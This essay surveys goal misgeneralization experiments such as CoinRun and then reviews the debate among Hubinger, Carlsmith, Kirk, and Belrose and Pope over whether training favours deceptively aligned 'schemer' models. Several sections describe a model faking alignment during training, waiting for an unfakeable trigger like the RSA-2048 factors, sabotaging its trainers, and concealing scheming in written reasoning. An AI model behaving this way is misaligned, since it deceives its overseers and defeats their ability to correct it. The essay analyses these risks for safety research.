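A more practical test of the claim is to change the data and see whether the shortcut goes away. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

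When they put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Success rates can be misleading here, since the coin is often on the agent's way to the end and the agent can get it without pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. That was only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that only moved and jumped to the right. The difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

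Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. The compression argument may explain why, since 2% of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels, far more than the 100 or so exceptions that outweighed 1,000 extra bits in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because an agent that maximizes reward isn't predicting labels.

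*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a narrower change to the data. During training, the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent also found coins in the other 80%, where it had never seen one.

This result best supports the claim that shortcuts come from the training data. The new training levels still fit more than one rule. An agent could have learned to look for coins only near the end, or to memorize the positions it had seen. Once the coin had moved even a little, going to the coin was apparently the simplest rule that still worked. The preference for simplicity that may have produced the shortcut would then also explain why such a small change in the data was enough.

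Some shortcuts are harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go there. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide. One possible reason is that an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so it gains little by learning to go to the cheese itself.

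### Balancing the birds

Designers can't always remove a shortcut by generating new data, as they can by moving the coin in a game. With an existing dataset such as Waterbirds, the usual remedy is to balance the four combinations of bird and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 pictures, so cutting every group to that size leaves 224 of the original 4,795.

In the balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird, so a perfect bird classifier saves a full bit per label. With 224 labels, that is 224 bits in total, compared with up to 1,400 on the full dataset. Balancing therefore removes most of the evidence for the intended rule along with the reason to use the background. If recognizing the birds takes more than 224 bits, listing the labels is the shortest description, so an ideal compressor would memorize them.

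Another option is to keep all the pictures and give more weight to the rare ones. There are about 19 times as many pictures of waterbirds on water as on land, so each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land would have to count about 19 times. But a network can memorize 56 pictures, and then the extra weight adds almost nothing to its loss. This may be why Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, combined their method of training on the worst-performing group with strong regularization, which makes memorizing harder.

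The calculation is less discouraging for networks that have already trained on other pictures. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining on a large general dataset can make the intended rule shorter to describe. A network that can already tell a duck from a sparrow needs few additional bits to sort birds into two classes, so even a small balanced dataset might be enough.

### When imbalance helps

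In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026), Chou and Hoang reported a case where a balanced dataset was worse than an unbalanced one of the same size, which should never happen if shortcuts come only from uninformative data. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to classify the sum as odd or even, and the shortcut was to classify the largest number instead.

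The researchers controlled how often the shortcut gave the right answer in 16,384 training examples, then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. They counted a training run as successful if the network got all 2,048 right at any check during training. The table shows the share of the 30 runs at each setting that succeeded. A transformer's attention heads select which elements of the sequence to combine.

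| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The smallest network's results fit the standard advice. It did best on balanced data and learned only the shortcut when the shortcut was right 90% of the time. The largest network usually succeeded on the most unbalanced data but never on balanced data. Chou and Hoang got the same 77% when they used the first number in the sequence as the shortcut.

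Chou and Hoang trace the effect to the gradients that drive training. A network quickly learns a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Examples where the shortcut works then have almost no loss and contribute little to further learning. The exceptions still have large losses, so they contribute most. In the largest network, their gradient was on average about 17 times as large as that of the other examples by the end of training. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the sum without first giving up the shortcut. With balanced data, the network never learns a strong shortcut, so this process doesn't start. They report measurements that fit this explanation but haven't tested it by intervening on the gradients.

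The compression argument makes the wrong prediction here. With balanced data, a network that computes the sum correctly saves one bit per example compared with one that uses the shortcut, or 16,384 bits in total. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, computing the sum saves only about 0.47 bits per example, or about 7,700 bits. Learning the sum would therefore help an ideal compressor more with balanced data, but the two-layer networks learned it less often from that data. The rule "add the numbers and check whether the result is odd" also has a short description, so the obstacle seems to be that gradient descent has trouble finding it.

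On balanced data, the shortcut was right only half the time, and the largest network failed without relying on it, so the result doesn't mean that balancing causes shortcuts. Chou and Hoang didn't test any of the usual methods for balancing or reweighting data. On an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data. With stronger weight decay, the largest network reached a perfect score on the most unbalanced data in 21 of 30 runs, but later lost it in 15 of those.

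Imbalance helped in all four main tasks, two of which required finding the remainder after dividing the sum by three. A second layer helped less consistently. In one of the remainder tasks, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

### Changing the data or the learner

Researchers can test whether the data or the learner helps cause a shortcut by changing one and keeping the other the same. If the shortcut goes away, the original version of whatever they changed helped cause it, though the other may have contributed too.

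| Case | Different data, same learner | Different learner, same data |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduces failures | Two parts of one agent learn different wrong goals |
| Colored digits | More data, or a less reliable color, moves the network to the digit | Not tested |
| Odd and even sums | Raising the shortcut's reliability from 50% to 90% raises the largest network's success rate from 0% to 77% | With a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the smallest network succeeds in 0% of runs and the largest in 77% |
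| Puli and colleagues' linear task | Their theorem applies only if exceptions are rare | A new loss function raises accuracy from under 40% to nearly 100% |

CoinRun is the clearest case where changing the data worked, but it also shows that the data don't determine which wrong goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Although both components had trained on the same levels, one had learned to go right and the other to value being at the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases.

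Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the learner more fully. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Color and shape both identified the goal perfectly, so training didn't favor either rule. When they then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's color channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only a different random seed could change an agent's preference. The data were at fault in that they fit more than one preference, but the seed helped determine which one an agent learned. Because chance can reverse the preference, it is hard to call it sound inference from the data,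 or even a preference for the simpler rule.

Chou and Hoang's results pass both tests. Someone who saw only the smallest network's results would advise balancing the data, but the largest network's results support the opposite advice. On these tasks, the effect of changing the data depends on the learner, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the shortcuts to either one.

In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the learner is more responsible for the shortcut, because the data already contained a perfect feature and about 100 exceptions to the shortcut. The new loss does add information, since equal margins on all examples are a good idea only if some feature works equally well for all of them. But the standard loss also contains an assumption, which suits this task less well.

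Some changes to the learner also involve new data. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that trained on the usual levels and then continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. From these levels, it could learn that the coin isn't always at the end. The paper reports that ACE generalized to the right goal. The standard agent never saw those levels, so ACE's success isn't evidence that the learner alone was at fault.

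### When "a data problem" is true by definition

Designers could remove almost any shortcut by adding enough labeled examples of situations where it fails. If "a data problem" just means that a different dataset would have prevented the failure, then almost every shortcut is a data problem, and no experiment could show otherwise. Blaming the learner can be just as uninformative, because for any dataset and any intended rule, one can imagine a learner that is already biased toward that rule.

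Blaming the data is a meaningful claim only if it means that the dataset contained too little evidence for the intended rule, by a standard that doesn't depend on what the learner learned. The crossover formula can provide that standard if the description lengths come from outside the learner. A dataset with no exceptions to the shortcut, such as CoinRun's original levels, then clearly contains too little evidence. In Puli and colleagues' task, "copy the second number" is about as short as "use the sign of the first", so very few exceptions should have been enough. The dataset met that requirement, so the shortcut there is the learner's fault. The same is true of Shah and colleagues' networks, which preferred a partly unreliable feature even with 40,000 examples, if the features' description lengths are measured by the number of straight cuts.

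In prequential coding, the description lengths depend on the learner, and this can change the verdict. A feature that a network learns slowly gets a long description, so the network's failure to use it looks like a sensible response to limited data, however odd the network's inductive biases are. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their description lengths depend on the prior knowledge in the learning algorithm. Their account can predict when a network will use a shortcut, but showing that the network's behavior matches its biases doesn't justify those biases.

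In some cases, no further fact settles whether a shortcut comes from the data or the network. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per example. The network needs more than 4,000 examples before it favors the intended rule, so with only 3,000 it uses the shortcut. If pretraining cuts the extra length to 500 bits, the threshold drops to 2,000 examples, and the network learns the intended rule from the same 3,000. It is correct to say either that the dataset was too small or that the first network knew too little, and the designers can choose whichever remedy is cheaper.

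Designers can't use training data to choose between two rules if they can't produce examples on which the rules differ. In a video game, they can easily create such an example by moving a coin, once someone has thought of it. But an honest and a deceptive model might behave identically in every situation the designers can create during training. In that case, no dataset of behavior they could build would distinguish the two models, and which one training produces would depend on the learner's inductive bias, unless the designers can find another kind of evidence.

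## The argument that simplicity favors deceptive models

Suppose a model has the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over the whole future, and knows enough about the world to realize it is in training. Training will change that goal if the model grabs coins whenever it can, but if it does exactly what its trainers reward, it may keep the goal and get a chance to pursue it later.

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that inductive bias favors a deceptive model over one that shares the trainers' goal when the two behave identically, partly because the deceptive model is simpler.

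Trainers could try to expose a deceptive model by staging opportunities to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to catch some early deceptive models, but a more capable one could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that nobody can fake. One example, which Hubinger takes from Paul Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could check proposed factors by multiplying them, but the trainers couldn't find the correct ones to show it.

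### Three kinds of model that do equally well

Hubinger assumes that training eventually becomes so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands the trainers' goal can get a perfect score. His example is moving the coin in CoinRun, so his argument begins where better data have already removed the shortcuts. He thinks three kinds of model could remain, and he illustrates them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God looks for people who follow the Bible:

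- An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built into it. Jesus follows the Bible because he already wants everything that God wants.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it. Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what it tells him to do. "Corrigible" means open to correction, and Hubinger calls the part of the model that identifies the trainers' goal a pointer.
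- A deceptive model has some other goal and does what the trainers want as a means to it. Blaise Pascal follows the Bible to stay out of hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics.

A model might also mislead people by telling its trainers falsehoods to please them, without any further plan. Hubinger calls such a model dishonest but not deceptively aligned.

### Whether the path of training matters

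Because researchers understand inductive biases poorly, Hubinger makes his case under each of two opposite assumptions. If path dependence is low, training runs end at essentially the same solution, so one can compare the finished models and ask which one the bias favors. If path dependence is high, chance differences early in training affect the result, so one has to ask which kind of model gradient descent is likely to reach first.

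Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers have fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data and found that some generalized very differently from others, which suggests high path dependence. So do the maze agents whose preference for color or shape changed with the random seed. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites the Oxford group's finding that trained networks and random ones that fit the data tend to compute the same functions. He also cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on the exact rule. An audience member pointed out that grokking stopped happening in the experiment without weight decay, so the preference for the exact rule may come from that penalty. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

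### The comparison of description lengths

The simplicity argument belongs to the low-path-dependence case. Hubinger begins with a counting argument, a kind of inference that critics reject. He compares how many models of each kind could perform well in training. Essentially one model has the trainers' goal as its own (the "Jesus" model), because only one goal exactly matches theirs. Several models have a pointer to that goal ("Luther" models), because different pointers can identify the same goal. Far more models are deceptive ("Pascal" models), because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to play along.

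He then makes the comparison more concrete by dividing a model into three parts:

description length ≈ world model + search procedure + goal

The world model holds the model's knowledge, and the search procedure finds ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger argues that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so their complexity differs only in the length of the goal's description.

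| Kind of model | What its goal must specify | Effect of a more complicated trainers' goal |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Everything the trainers want | Longer description |
| Corrigibly aligned | The simplest pointer that always leads to what they want | Longer description |
| Deceptive | The simplest goal that extends far into the future | No change |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the trainers' goal takes 1,000 bits to specify, the pointer 300 and the simplest long-term goal 100. If each additional bit halves a model's probability, the deceptive model is 2^200 times as likely as the corrigibly aligned one and 2^900 times as likely as the internally aligned one. If the trainers' goal is complicated enough, the deceptive model is the most likely of the three by this measure.

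Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly, and this conclusion goes well beyond the existing evidence. Nothing in the Oxford group's seven-input networks corresponds to a world model or a goal.

Mark Xu published an earlier version of the argument in 2020. It also starts by counting models. A capable model pursues most things as means to something else, so most models that pursue any given goal probably do so as a means. But Xu's comparison of description lengths instead slightly favored the corrigibly aligned model. All three kinds of model need a description of the trainers' goal in their world model. An internally aligned model needs a second copy to serve as its own goal, a corrigibly aligned model adds only a pointer, and a deceptive model adds some other goal. Xu expected that other goal to be left over from earlier in training and to resemble the trainers' goal, which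 would make it longer than a pointer.

Xu granted that a deceptive model with an extremely simple goal would be the shortest of all, but saw no plausible series of small improvements that would lead gradient descent to it. Hubinger's result depends on low path dependence, because training must be able to find the simplest long-term goal even if nothing earlier led toward it. Xu still expected deception, but mainly because of the order in which models learn things.

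### Whether the deceptive model needs the trainers' goal too

An audience member asked Hubinger whether a deceptive model would be more complex, since it must have its own goal and also understand the training process. Hubinger replied by distinguishing a network's weights, which are learned in training, from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. He said a deceptive model's weights don't need a separate description of the trainers' goal, because the model can work out what they want from its general knowledge each time. This takes more computation but adds no description to the weights.

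Robert Kirk raised this objection in a comment on the published talk. He argued that to do well in training, a deceptive model must represent the trainers' goal in its world model, along with some way for its search procedure to aim at that goal. If an internally aligned model's world model lacks these things, the two world models differ in length and don't cancel out when the models are compared. If it has them, the aligned model's goal can refer to the representation already in its world model. That reference would probably be about as short as the deceptive model's goal, which is also likely to refer to something in the world model.

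Kirk's point undermines the comparison with an internally aligned model, since a model that already knows what its trainers want doesn't need to describe it again. Hubinger's distinction between weights and activations doesn't restore the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity, because if general knowledge is enough for a deceptive model to work out what the trainers want, it is also enough for a corrigibly aligned model.

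That leaves the pointer, which Hubinger thinks is hard to get right. It could point to the number in the computer that records the reward, to whatever the person in a certain chair says, or to the wishes of Bob, the head of the company. Each would give the wrong answer in some situation. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raises the duckling. A deceptive model avoids this problem because it does whatever it believes training rewards. So the pointer may well take more bits than a simple long-term goal, but Hubinger's argument doesn't show how many more.

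### The case in which the path does matter

Under high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many steps gradient descent would need to reach each kind of model and how much each step would improve performance, instead of comparing the simplicity and speed of the finished models. All three paths start from a model with proxies, which are rough goals such as "go right" or "get things that look like coins".

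To produce an internally aligned model, training would have to perfect these proxies before the model learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy helps less than the last, while learning about the world keeps helping. Training could produce a corrigibly aligned model only by replacing the proxies with a pointer and then correcting it in one unusual situation after another. A deceptive model would only require training to extend a proxy into the future, from coins in this episode to coins forever. The model's existing ability to plan would then lead it to do what training rewards, and its performance would immediately become as good as its understanding allowed. Its goal would then hardly affect its score, so training would do little to change that goal.

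Here Hubinger claimed only that the change is small, which doesn't require the finished model to be simple. Kirk doubted that the change is small, because a model needs some concept of the long term before it can have long-term goals, and some proxies are tied to a particular time, such as "start wrapping up near the end of the task". He also questioned why a model would understand the trainers' goal so much better than it pursued it. If training improves that understanding because the model uses it to choose its actions, the two should improve together, leaving no gap between them for deception to close.

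### Which kind of simplicity

The most detailed assessment of the simplicity argument is Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which discusses "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are often vague about what simplicity means, and he distinguishes three senses.

"Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program needed to reproduce the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Hubinger mainly has this measure in mind, and like Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the choice of language. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

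The third sense, "trivial simplicity", just means having a high prior probability. If half the people in a town are men, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. In this sense, "training produces a schemer" is a simple hypothesis if there are very many possible schemers. But that doesn't mean any particular schemer has a short algorithm. Hubinger's talk connects the two ideas by treating the number of Pascals as a first estimate of their simplicity. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is stronger without the connection to simplicity.

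It is also uncertain whether training favors simplicity in either of the first two senses. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for thinking it does is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work that earns reward. He mentions the Oxford group's experiments as another possible reason, but says he hasn't studied them in depth.

He adds that one common explanation of simplicity bias doesn't extend easily to goals. If simple rules do well because patterns in the world are simple, that is a reason to prefer simple beliefs, but not simple goals, because there is no true goal for a model to discover. This objection is weaker against the Oxford group's account, in which the bias exists before the network has seen any data. Such a bias could apply to goals whether or not simple goals are better.

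### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to put an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of that goal would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

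Even this is too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. The comparison therefore depends on how much extra machinery a model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith's example is a person who knows both "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that pursuing it takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

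Carlsmith thinks the best remaining version of the argument is that some concepts may be easier to point to than others. Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the trainers' goal at position 12,634. If any of the first 100 concepts would make a suitable goal for a schemer, pointing to that one instead would save a few bits. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has seven, so this saves at least seven bits. For a more general limit, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit label is then enough to point to a typical concept. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

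Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why training favors simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if training picks each model with a probability that halves for every additional bit, a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer 2^50, or about a million billion, times as likely. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger assumes something like this, but doesn't take it for granted. So his estimate counters the argument only if training favors simple goals because they free parameters.

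Training might still overcome odds like these. Hubinger describes the task as being some number of bits "underwater". Trainers who were 10 bits short might need only a modest change, such as combining several models, while those who were 10,000 bits short might have to rethink training entirely. He didn't know which was closer to the truth, but Carlsmith's 50 bits would be near the easier end. Carlsmith also considers odds of 2^100 to one in favor of schemers. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of possible goals, 100 extra steps would offset those odds, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million steps. Training would take those extra steps only if a non-schemer performed better or fit training's other biases better.

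Carlsmith also doubts an odd prediction of this argument. If training strongly favors simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that were "maximize hydrogen", the model would end up with that goal even if its training had been entirely about gold coins. One could reply that goals related to training are simpler for the model to adopt, but then the trainers' own goal would get the same advantage.

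Such strong pressure would also weaken a model's motive to deceive. A model usually has a reason to play along only if doing so protects its goal, and it doesn't if training will keep simplifying the goal anyway. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that the model might play along in case its goal is already the one that training's biases favor. He replies that a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest wouldn't have this reason.

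### The extra computation that deception needs

A schemer has to think about things that other models can ignore. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending, without falling for a trap. If it also sabotages its trainers' work, it must avoid getting caught. Carlsmith compares this sabotage to spying on the Manhattan Project, where a spy who damages equipment can't just act like a loyal employee, as one who only listens can.

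To estimate how much computation the extra reasoning takes, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. By his more generous estimate, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The share of computation used is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, so he concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more.

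The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody has established how much computation is equivalent to one parameter in training. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and lists ways it could fail. A network might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. But storing the conclusion could use some of the parameters that the simpler goal saved. The reasoning may also need its own parameters, which Hubinger's division into three parts leaves out.

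Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are slower, which he says gives some hope. But he doubts that developers can use this difference in speed, because a strong preference for fast algorithms would make models worse. Developers build larger models to run longer computations, which he thinks allow simpler algorithms that generalize better. As evidence, he shows that among language models of different sizes trained to translate, the smallest ones that could fit the training data had the worst test performance.

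This evidence is hard to interpret because limiting a model's size restricts both how many parameters it can use and how long it can compute. The result could equally be evidence against a preference for parameter simplicity. Carlsmith also reports an objection from Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that the large models of 2023 didn't fit their training data completely, so they may not behave like the small models in the experiment. And if a schemer's extra reasoning uses more resources than its simple goal saves, even a mild preference for speed might be enough to make training favor a model that doesn't scheme.

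Carlsmith suggests that trainers could also make deception more difficult by putting models under time pressure, making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps, and having models plan in writing that people can read. In 2022 Hubinger guessed that requiring written reasoning would be worth only about two bits. A model that reasons in writing has some incentive to be brief, which discourages unnecessary scheming, but it could learn to scheme without making it obvious in the text.

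### How much weight the argument bears

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, all else being equal. But he thinks the difference may be very small, and that simplicity adds little to the other reasons for expecting schemers. He considers the extra reasoning schemers must do a more substantial disadvantage. Larger influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could outweigh either effect.

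He nevertheless puts the overall chance at about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would be performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later. This estimate assumes standard training methods and a model that has coherent goals and understands its situation. Hubinger was more pessimistic. In the comments on his talk, he put the chance of eventually getting a deceptive model at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% if they keep scaling up GPT-style language modeling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

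Much of Carlsmith's 25% comes from his "hazy counting argument". Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so without a good reason to think that training avoids all of them, he takes scheming seriously. He doesn't treat every model that fits the data as equally likely, because training may favor one kind of model even if there are fewer models of that kind, just as someone who likes Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

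## The reply that good generalization counts against expecting deception

Most functions that fit a training set are useless on new inputs, so anyone who predicted training results by counting functions would expect networks to overfit. Networks usually generalize instead. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that predictions of deception rest on the same mistaken counting, and that without it there is very little reason to expect deceptive models. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1%.

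### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope mainly argue against the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith describes, without endorsing it, in *The counting argument for scheming*. They compare it to an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false.

| Step | Deception | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward | A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize |
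| 2 | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward | An overfitted network can do almost anything on new inputs |
| 3 | So there are more schemers among the models that get high reward | So there are more overfitted networks among those that fit the data |
| 4 | So training will probably produce a schemer | So training will probably produce an overfitted network |

Belrose and Pope illustrate the overfitting column with a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit. They tried to compute the share of these that get more than half of the other problems right, but the answer was too small for their software. By a rough calculation, it is one in 10^185,000,000. If training were equally likely to pick any function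 that fits, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from these examples, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided that programmers adjust the initial weights and training step size to suit the width. Counting functions would also lead us to the wrong prediction here, that a larger network generalizes worse because it can express more functions, most of them bad.

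Neural networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for making mistakes on a second set of examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training data correctly but got less than 53% of new examples right, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Many of these bad solutions were close to the good one in parameter space, so gradient descent could have ended up at one of them.

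### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some. The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. It fails even for dice when applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never land on a corner. It also gives any event a 50% chance if the only outcomes considered are that it happens or that it doesn't.

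*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If one picks the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
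- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. Counting an AI system's possible goals also involves choosing what to spread probability over, and a different choice could give a very different answer.

A commenter on that post objected that human-friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities. The post's author replied that, of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the things counted are from how training works. Belrose and Pope think it provides none.

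Rejecting the principle altogether also creates a problem. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith imagines a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer, with nothing else known. It seems reasonable to give any particular resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. He wants an explanation of why spreading probability evenly is sensible here but not for an AI system's goals. One difference is that a town is already divided into people, while there is no agreed way to divide up the space of goals.

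### Whether a network has a goal to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted version of the principle of indifference. He says that when one thing explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the possibilities for the thing that does the explaining. This restriction could save the argument for expecting deception. If a model's goal explains its behavior, we could count possible goals without counting behaviors, and the parallel with overfitting would fail because it counts behaviors.

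Belrose and Pope reply that behavior is more basic than goals. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of those habits. They call the opposing view goal realism, and associate it with the idea that a model has a "goal slot" whose contents one could replace without changing the rest of the model.

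One of their reasons, for which they quote Beren Millidge, is that a model with a replaceable goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it. A network that specializes in its task can do without that information.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest score. If it considered enough plans, it would start to find ones that fool the scorer, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason why it would find a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the scorer learned from ordinary medical plans and would not give blackmail an especially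 good score.

Their last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because in a frog's surroundings the dots usually are flies. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it is a problem for the idea of a precise inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise goal, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training.

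This example does little to reduce the worry about deception. A frog will snap at a black pellet whether we say it aims at dots or has a habit of snapping at them. Its behavior in situations that selection didn't cover is what matters. One commenter made this point about people, noting that fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China, although evolution selected people for having descendants.

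Carlsmith adds that goals often explain behavior. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can work out that the ticket will get him there. If AI systems plan this way, a summary of their habits seems to leave something out. Belrose and Pope have since clarified that they weren't denying that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. They offered the section on goals as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

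Their objection is stronger against Hubinger's formula, which divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and a goal. If the goal isn't a separate part, we can't hold the rest of the model fixed and compare goals by length, and it is unclear what counting goals would mean.

### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote a memo after reading a draft of the essay and published it as *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He agrees that the counting argument provides about zero evidence. His more specific objection is that it counts functions and ignores how many parameter settings produce each one. A sound version would have to estimate what share of the parameter space leads to scheming. Turner thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and that anyone who could do it for future networks could probably also make fundamental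 contributions to the theory of generalization.

His conclusion is narrower than the memo's title suggests. It concerns models trained on large amounts of text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. He sets aside systems deliberately trained to act on their own, and says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy.

Hubinger agrees that counting functions is unsound, and says he never meant to do it. He illustrates the error with data points that lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while countless others pass through the points but differ from the line between them. But many programs compute the line, because one can lengthen the shortest such program with any amount of text that has no effect.

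Another commenter's example lets us put numbers on this. Suppose a network is a file of 8 million bits, and a table of the training data takes up 4 million of them. The other 4 million can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 files contain the table. If a program for the correct rule takes 1,000 bits, 2^7,999,000 files contain it. Files with the rule therefore outnumber files with the table by a factor of 2^3,999,000. Counting files predicts generalization for the same reason that the Oxford group expects random parameters to favor simple functions.

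Hubinger's version of the argument survives the parallel with overfitting, but it no longer follows from the number of goals that would make a model scheme. It depends on how many bits it takes to describe an honest model and a deceptive one, a comparison that Kirk and Carlsmith questioned.

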